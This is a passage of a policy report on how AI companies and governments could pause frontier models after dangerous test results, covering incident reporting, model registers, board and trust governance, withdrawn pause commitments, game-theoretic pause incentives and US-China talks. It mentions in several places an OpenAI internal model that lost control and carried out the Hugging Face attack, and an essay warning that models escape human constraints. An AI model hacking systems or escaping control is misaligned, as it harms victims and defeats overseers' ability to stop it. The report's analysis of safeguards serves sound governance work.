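Invited investigators face a different pressure, because a company can refuse to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their work might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A law that gave accredited investigators access after serious incidents would make them less dependent on a company's willingness to invite them.

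### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, alerts people who can fix urgent hazards, and publishes the lessons. The FAA normally waives fines and suspensions for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

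Denmark provides evidence that people report more when they are protected. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a new system began in 2001 and 980 in the year after, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic company Naviair. A new law had promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment, but it had also made it an offence not to report, so it isn't clear from the figures which change mattered most. An agency can learn very little from 15 reports a year, but the increase doesn't prove that flying became safer.

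AI incident reporting could use the same basic design, with an independent body to receive reports and protection for companies that report accidents promptly. Companies would be harder to keep anonymous than airline pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that could have lost control of more than a thousand advanced agents. The body could publish a warning without naming the company, but rivals would often guess which one it was.

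California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how punishing incidents can conflict with learning from them. The state is seeking penalties and court orders, and the attorney general has used OpenAI's own count of lost-control incidents to argue that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's objection that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents carefully.

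Complete immunity for companies that report dangerous findings would be a mistake, because a company could then run reckless tests and avoid liability by reporting the results. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators from using a prompt report as evidence when seeking fines, while still letting them order changes and sue over facts they find independently. The protection should end if the company lied, acted deliberately or ignored earlier warnings. It should not limit victims' claims for compensation.

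### What should a model register contain?

After confirming a dangerous finding, a regulator has to identify the models and uses that the pause covers. It could call every frontier developer, since there are so few. A register would be most useful for finding models that have never been public, products built on the failed model, and clients with private access.

| Information | How a pause would use it |
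|---|---|
| Name, version and cryptographic fingerprint | To identify the exact model |
| Training compute, start date and expected end date | To find training runs that may have to stop |
| Base model, and any models whose outputs it learned from | To find close relatives of the failed model |
| Dangerous capability results, with the date and version of each test | To decide which models need a new test |
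| Internal uses, private clients and public services | To find everyone whose access may have to end |
| A contact available at any hour | To deliver the warning |

Several governments already collect some of this information. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. China requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but this requirement doesn't cover models used only inside a company. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered American developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. The order came close to creating a register of models in training, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

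### Models that the public never sees

SB 53 gives California a limited view of internal deployment. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, although they can propose a different reasonable schedule. A company that files at the end of each quarter might wait until 30 September to mention a problem from early July. The law also doesn't require a list of internal models, so the state might not learn from the summary that a company has a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

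The state also has to restrict access to these summaries. SB 53 allows it to send incident reports to the federal government but does not similarly allow it to send summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because internal models are among the most likely sources of information about national security. A simple amendment could let the state share the summaries with federal experts under the same confidentiality rules.

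Private sales are another gap, as *Response to coordinated pausing* warned in 2023. SB 53 partly closes it by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, so supplying a new frontier model to a single client should require a public transparency report. But the report need not name the client, and a developer can sell a slightly modified version of an existing model without publishing a new report. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secret model for the Pentagon might never be publicly reported.

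A confidential register could record private clients by sector and country, with their names available only during a pause. The regulator could then ask the developer to cut off a client, and check with the client that access had ended. Secret military models would need a separate register run by officials with security clearance. Leaving these models out would give developers a reason to move their most dangerous work into government contracts.

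Registering models would take little staff time. If ten developers each registered 20 models a year and spent 40 hours on each entry, the whole industry would need about four full-time employees. A leak could be much more damaging, because foreign spies would learn from a complete register which companies had the strongest unreleased models and what those models could do. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping test results separate from client names, recording who opens each entry, and never collecting model parameters or details of where companies store them.

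## Who inside a company can stop a model?

A company can announce a pause while its staff keep working, as the 2023 response to Alaga and Schuett warned. A pause can also fail because nobody orders it. After the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Twenty-eight days later, the company halted work on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings several months before the first break-ins.

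Even a board with the legal power to stop a model may be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees had money at stake in a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board that ordered an unpopular pause could meet the same resistance, although this dispute wasn't about a failed test.

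### From the test team to the board

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether development and deployment may go ahead. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

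The board and the trust need to approve the report themselves only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The extra check makes sense here because every developer can argue that someone else will build the dangerous model anyway.

The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions about models, oversees compliance and receives reports of violations, which are jobs that many industries separate. Staff can instead report violations to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a director. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but the policy sets no such rule for the officer.

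Internal use of a model gets a looser check than its release. If Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about those risks.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees them. The terms of OpenAI's restructuring, which Delaware's attorney general reviewed in October 2025, let this committee halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The terms don't expressly mention halting a training run.

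Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework names three internal councils that may approve the response to a dangerous model. It joins them with "and/or", so outsiders can't tell which one makes the final decision.

| | Who can halt training | Who can halt internal use | Who can halt release | Check from outside management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | The same | Board; the trust through the directors it elects, and directly when the case for continuing depends heavily on rivals' risks |
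| OpenAI | Company leaders, whose framework requires a halt at the "Critical" level | Company leaders | Company leaders, or the foundation's committee | Foundation and its committee |
| Google DeepMind | Managers, under a plan approved by one or more councils | The same | The same | Alphabet's board |

Each company's board can also order a halt, because the executives answer to it. But boards meet only occasionally, so they are badly placed to act first. None of the three published policies clearly lets the people running a test stop the work themselves.

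### Trusts, foundations and ordinary boards

Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes, so they could protect a pause they supported from angry shareholders. Google DeepMind has no separate legal power to resist its parent. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

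Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

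Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect this purpose. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to the filing, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

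If the trustees wanted a pause and Dario Amodei refused, they couldn't dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They could replace their three directors with people who favoured a pause, but would still need a fourth vote. The seventh director would probably decide the matter, unless one of the founders' choices changed sides.

The founders strengthened their position shortly before the listing. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), Anthropic's first draft of the filing gave them no special share, and a later draft added one with no fixed end date. If the seven founders can't agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders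 leave. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

OpenAI's foundation has more power on paper, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Under the Delaware terms, those directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, which would make a pause easier to defend.

But almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The foundation also received about 26% of the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI reportedly sought in September, a stake that size would be worth about $364 billion, so the foundation would lose a lot of money if a pause hurt the company. Anthropic's trustees have much less formal control but no such conflict.

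### Could shareholders challenge a pause in court?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must inform themselves before they decide, and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders. If they do, the business judgment rule keeps courts from second-guessing a decision merely because it lost money. Alphabet's directors could defend a pause by arguing that the delay would cost the company less than the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow a disaster.

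Directors would be in a weaker legal position if they announced that they were putting humanity ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that craigslist's controlling directors had adopted to preserve the site's public-service culture. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), an investor argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta might do to the rest of the economy, where most of its shareholders also invest. The court rejected this and held that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company. So an ordinary board doesn't have to consider that an engineered pandemic would damage almost every investor's other holdings.

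A public benefit corporation's directors can openly sacrifice profit for safety. The law protects their choice if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A pause after a model fails a weapons test should easily meet that standard. If Anthropic received a very high takeover offer from a buyer it considered reckless, its directors would have better grounds to refuse than Twitter's board had when Elon Musk bid for the company in 2022.

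The same law gives the public no way to demand a pause, because only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, those suing must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading, so about 20,600 shares would be enough. An investor who lost money in a pause could therefore sue fairly easily, though the case would probably fail. Someone who feared the company's next model would have to buy shares before suing.

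Directors may face more legal danger if they ignore a warning. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for learning about food safety problems. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A court would probably consider model safety as central to an AI company as food and aircraft safety were to these two. A written report of a failed test would then put strong pressure on directors, since they could no longer plead ignorance.

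### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), the company raised $81 billion and ended the day worth $1.3 trillion. Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily overrule its founders. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) claims that they will have "zero voice". This is a slight exaggeration, because each public share carries a vote, but those votes can't defeat the founders when the founders agree. Investors in a listed company can sometimes push out leaders who put a social mission first. In 2020 about 99% of votes at the French food company Danone supported making it a "company with a mission". Nine months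 later, after a campaign by investors unhappy with its financial results, the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had proposed the change. Anthropic's structure would make it much harder for investors to force out its leaders.

People inside the company can still push against a pause. Each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion after the first day, so a pause that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them over $2 billion. Employees would also lose money, and the 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed how much influence they can have.

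Anthropic also plans to spend $900 billion on computing by 2045. If it spread the spending evenly, three months of computing would cost about $12 billion. A pause on training would waste only part of that, because customers would still use existing models. Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash, so it could afford a short pause. Its business plan may be a bigger obstacle. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that approach fails.

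Listing may help safety in other ways. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for them to claim they were misled if it later pauses. A listed company also risks a fraud suit if it keeps promising a model that it has quietly stopped building. It would probably have to announce a long pause fairly soon, and its rivals would hear about it too. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that this transparency could be as powerful as Anthropic's special governance structure.

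There is some early evidence that Anthropic still takes costly precautions now that its shares are listed. By 30 November, 11 days after trading began, it had announced that it was postponing its next main training run.

OpenAI has chosen to hold off on an IPO. TheWrap quotes Altman calling this "an ill-advised moment to go public", given concerns about safety. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can press for faster growth just as public shareholders can.

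### Promises to halt, and what became of them

Several companies have promised to stop in certain circumstances, and the three leading ones have all since added conditions or removed the promise.

| Developer | Original promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures | Removed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards | Since April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
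| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put work on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready | Since February 2025, its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The promise had no legal force.

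The best-known promise was Anthropic's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if necessary, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has since dropped it, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

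GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But the company turned some stronger protections it had required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry.

The change still damaged trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

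Anthropic's reasoning is a fairly strong argument against pausing alone, and Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated pause partly for that reason. It is a weaker defence of the earlier promise, because competition was already obvious in 2023 and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the others race ahead, hasn't yet arisen.

One commitment to delay remains. Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed if two conditions are met: it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It announced in November that it had met the definition for that threshold, so the commitment now depends mainly on the second condition, which will almost never hold in a close race. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing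 in other cases, which leaves it free to decide.

Companies can also revise these policies quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. A 90-day delay before any weakening takes effect would prevent a company from dropping a promise in the week it has to keep it.

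### Have companies ever held a model back?

Companies have delayed or restricted models several times.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the largest version | About nine months | Fear of misuse, such as fake news |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Release | Until March 2023 | Fear of setting off a race |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | Release | Several weeks | More safety tests |
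| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release; selected partners had access | Anthropic set no date | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI's internal research model, July 2026 | Training and use | From 25 July | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Some internal work | Until security improved | A critical threshold for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Main training run | At least six weeks | Alignment and security |

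In the early cases, companies held back only releases. They began to stop training or internal work in 2026. The Astra case is closest to a conditional pause, because OpenAI linked it to a threshold in its own framework. In most of the others, executives chose when to stop and what would count as enough. These cases show that companies will sometimes accept a delay of weeks or months, but not that a company would obey a rule its leaders disagreed with.

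Holding back can also be expensive. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still keeping Claude private, and became far better known.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Donald Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits":

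- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
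- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord gives a reasonable outline of who should oversee whom, but it doesn't require anyone to stop a model. A committee could find a serious problem and let training continue while staff worked on a fix, because the accord sets no danger threshold and no deadline for repairs. Business Standard points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator, and the questions about access and independence that arose with embedded evaluators remain open.

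The board committee may be the most useful part, because directors who ignore a written warning are easier to sue. Anthropic already has such a committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. It also reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety but had not named anyone to it.

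### Do safety structures resist commercial pressure?

Other industries have tried most of these structures, with mixed results. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, any worker had the right to stop unsafe work. In April 2010, when the well was weeks behind schedule, the crew misread a test showing that it wasn't properly sealed, and nobody used that right. The well blew out that night, and 11 people died.

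Safety reviewers can face undue pressure when they depend on the company they review. Boeing pays some of its employees to check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later published, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

Drug trials provide a better example. In December 2006 Pfizer was testing the heart drug torcetrapib in 15,000 patients, and had spent about $800 million on it. An independent monitoring board found that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and advised Pfizer to stop. Pfizer ended the trial within about a day, and its shares fell more than 10% on the next trading day. The board's members could see results that Pfizer's managers could not, and they had agreed in advance when to recommend stopping. Pfizer also knew that regulators would eventually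 see the deaths. An AI company could copy the independent board fairly easily, but no regulator has comparable power over it.

The best statistical evidence comes from banks. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk managers, partly by checking whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. But cautious banks may have hired stronger risk managers, so the managers' strength and independence may explain only part of the difference.

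### A plan for stopping and restarting

The most important choice in an internal response plan is how many people must agree to stop. Suppose a warning has to pass through three managers, and each passes on a real danger 80% of the time. The warning reaches the top in 51% of cases. If any of the three can stop the work alone, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of a stop rises to 99%. But if each would also wrongly stop 5% of harmless runs, the three together would stop 14% of them. A good compromise is to let one person impose a short stop and require a second decision to extend it.

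| When | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Stop the run, save the model and preserve the logs | Anyone on the test, security or on-call team |
| Within an hour | Cut the model's network connections and withdraw access from staff and agents | Security team |
| Within a day | Check the result and list related models and jobs | Test team, with an outside evaluator |
| Within two days | Extend or lift the stop | Risk officer and a director from the safety committee |
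| Every week | Compare computing logs with the list of permitted work | Internal auditors |
| Before restart | Approve the evidence and the first stage of work | Risk officer and safety committee, who must both agree |

The people who run the tests should not report to the executive responsible for launching the model, and their bonuses should not depend on the launch date. Internal auditors should report to the board committee, because the chief executive may have ordered the work they are checking. Securing the model matters even if everyone in the company obeys an order to stop, and Alaga and Schuett think that protecting it from theft might one day require military-grade security.

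Software should enforce the stop where possible. If the system that assigns chips rejects every job not on a permitted list, neither a researcher nor an AI agent can keep running unapproved jobs. The company should write that list before a pause. It could include serving existing customers and studying the failed model under tight security, but it should leave out experiments on better training methods, since they would make the jump in capability after the pause larger.

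Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice that companies should not promise release dates. Customer contracts should also let a company suspend a model at short notice, move customers to an older one and refund the difference. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed how heavily a customer can depend on a single model. Contracts with chip suppliers matter too, because a company that must pay for idle chips has a reason to restart early.

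Staff need protection beyond whistleblower law. A company could guarantee the pay and jobs of teams whose projects stop, and protect anyone who halts a run in good faith, even if the alarm proves false. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which makes a danger harder to hide. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

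Drills would show whether these arrangements work. An auditor could run an unannounced drill based on a fictional failed test and measure how long it takes for the last forbidden job to stop. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy included exercises for situations such as a pause in training, but the governance section of the July 2026 version has no equivalent. Drills are inexpensive, and a board could compare results from quarter to quarter.

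Restarting should be harder than stopping. The evidence would have to meet the safety threshold, and the risk officer and the board committee should each be able to block a restart. The company could first resume a small training run, then the full one, and allow wider internal use only after new tests.

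## Would rival companies and countries take part?

A company that knows how to stop a model may still keep it running if stopping would let a rival take the market. Alaga and Schuett listed this problem as developer buy-in. How hard it is to solve depends largely on how much a company gains by continuing alone and how much of the resulting harm it would bear.

### When does it pay to pause?

Suppose companies A and B would each earn $10 billion next year if both paused. A company that continues alone takes $6 billion of the other's earnings. If either company continues, a serious accident becomes possible, and this risk costs each of them an average of either $4 billion or $8 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. The table lists A's earnings first, in billions of dollars.

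| Choices | Risk costs each company $4 billion | Risk costs each company $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A continues, B pauses | 12, 0 | 8, −4 |
| A pauses, B continues | 0, 12 | −4, 8 |
| Both continue | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |

If the risk costs $4 billion, A earns more by continuing than by pausing, whatever B does. A earns $12 billion instead of $10 billion if B pauses, and $6 billion instead of nothing if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so A would continue even if it were certain that B would pause.

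If the risk costs $8 billion, A earns $10 billion by pausing alongside B and only $8 billion by continuing alone. Each company would now pause if it were sure the other would, but neither wants to pause alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Before subtracting the cost of the risk, A gains $6 billion by continuing alone instead of pausing with B. A should pause if the chance that B pauses is greater than this gain divided by the cost of the risk, which is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If the risk costs $4 billion, the threshold is 150%, so A should continue even if it is certain that B will pause.

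More rivals make a pause harder to start. If A needs four companies to pause and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, A should put the chance that all four will pause at 66%, below the 75% it requires.

This calculation includes only the harm a company expects to suffer itself. Most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on other people, so companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the world would clearly gain from a pause.

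Companies may also be more likely to keep the agreement if they expect to face the same choice again. In the $4 billion case, cheating once earns A an extra $2 billion. If B then refuses ever to pause again, A loses $4 billion in each later round. Keeping the agreement pays if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. This reasoning fails if a single round of cheating could win a permanent lead, which some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

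### How large must a penalty be?

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both companies pause. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, d the chance of detection and F the penalty. If a company that gets caught loses its whole gain, cheating earns it (1 − d) × G − d × F on average. A company therefore can't expect to gain from cheating if F is at least G(1 − d)/d.

With a gain of $10 billion, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

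| Chance of detection | Caught company loses its gain | Caught company keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $100 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $11.1 billion |

The last column applies to cases like the contractual penalty discussed earlier, where the company pays but keeps what it earned. When detection is good, taking away the gain greatly reduces the penalty needed. A regulator that catches 90% of cheats and makes them delete the forbidden model needs only a tenth of the penalty it would need if they could keep the model.

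Fines as large as those in current laws would deter companies only if inspectors caught almost every cheat. They would have to catch more than 99.99% under California's $1 million fine, and about 94% under a European fine of $600 million. Countries are harder to deter because no court can fine them effectively. The main penalty for a country that cheats would be that the other side resumes work, which may not deter a government that believes it has already won a decisive lead.

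### What company leaders agreed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals supported Amodei's September essay within nine hours. But they didn't all support the same thing. Amodei wanted to gain perhaps a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, partly by limiting the rate of progress. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, the Los Angeles Times reports. A company could follow Altman's version without accepting any common limit.

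Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators and argued that companies must also spread AI's benefits faster. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

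David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The companies can fairly reply that a long pause is risky, since the payoff table shows that a company that stops alone may lose badly. But that risk is a poor excuse for avoiding precautions that would set them back less. Anthropic and OpenAI have since partly met the challenge by letting in outside evaluators, and Anthropic has also delayed a training run.

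In November, OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, asked other developers to do the same and proposed using the measure for pacing, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. It could be the basis for a common limit because it would let companies compare their pretraining runs, but such a limit would miss gains from post-training, such as GLM-5.3's.

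### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and conceded that the government could set guardrails, but described none, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In the payoff table's terms, he was saying the gain from continuing alone is huge.

Two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump still insisted the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". By 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said the two countries would "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). His tone had changed, but neither government has published what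 the guardrails would be.

China's first public response to Amodei was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused American companies of "fearmongering". White reports that China had no plans to slow down. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the state-run Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

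Other Chinese officials took the danger more seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about AI's risks to the Communist Party and cybersecurity. In September China published a new AI safety framework that names loss of control as a risk. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

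In an essay published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, a writer using the name Qing Yuan went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The writer added that during an "intelligence explosion", they might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

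Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The essay also contains a long complaint about countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the development that worries Amodei most. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

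### From banning weapons to pausing development

Amodei ranked four kinds of international agreement from easiest to hardest. The last column gives the closest step the American and Chinese governments had taken by early December, or the main obstacle.

| Agreement | Nearest step or obstacle |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
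| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | The US expected to exchange testing methods with China |
| Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | Chinese companies openly pursue self-improvement; Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait |
| Pace or pause AI development as a whole | Trump and China's foreign ministry both rejected slowing down |

The evidence for the first two steps comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the military understanding in a television interview. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the exchange of testing methods before the Shenzhen meeting.

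Amodei compares the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The comparison is useful, but it understates how hard verification would be, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can measure the speed of research.

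Alaga and Schuett's scheme doesn't fit into this order because it would need the shared tests of the second level and, after a failed test, the stop of the fourth. It might still be easier to negotiate than a general pause, because neither country would give up anything until a test found a danger. A sensible first agreement could require each government to tell the other about a failed test, with no duty to stop. The governments would then use the incident channel for warnings as well as emergencies, although either might withhold results with military value.

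On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN process would answer part of Qing Yuan's complaint about exclusive clubs. But Qing Yuan also observes that international technical standards often take years to negotiate. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, may also stay out. In September, world leaders proposed controls on AI without either of them, according to a headline in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

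### Would a less careful rival take the lead?

Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the same pace and American developers stopped completely, a 12-month lead would last 12 months. If American developers instead slowed to half speed, it would last 24 months, because the gap would close half as fast. A six-month lead would last half as long in each case.

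Trump puts the US lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". By most estimates, open models, many of which are Chinese, lag the best closed models by four to seven months. Trump presents the lead as a reason not to slow down, but a larger lead would make slowing down safer for the United States. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the lead is bigger than Amodei suggests and that the risk of China pulling ahead is manageable.

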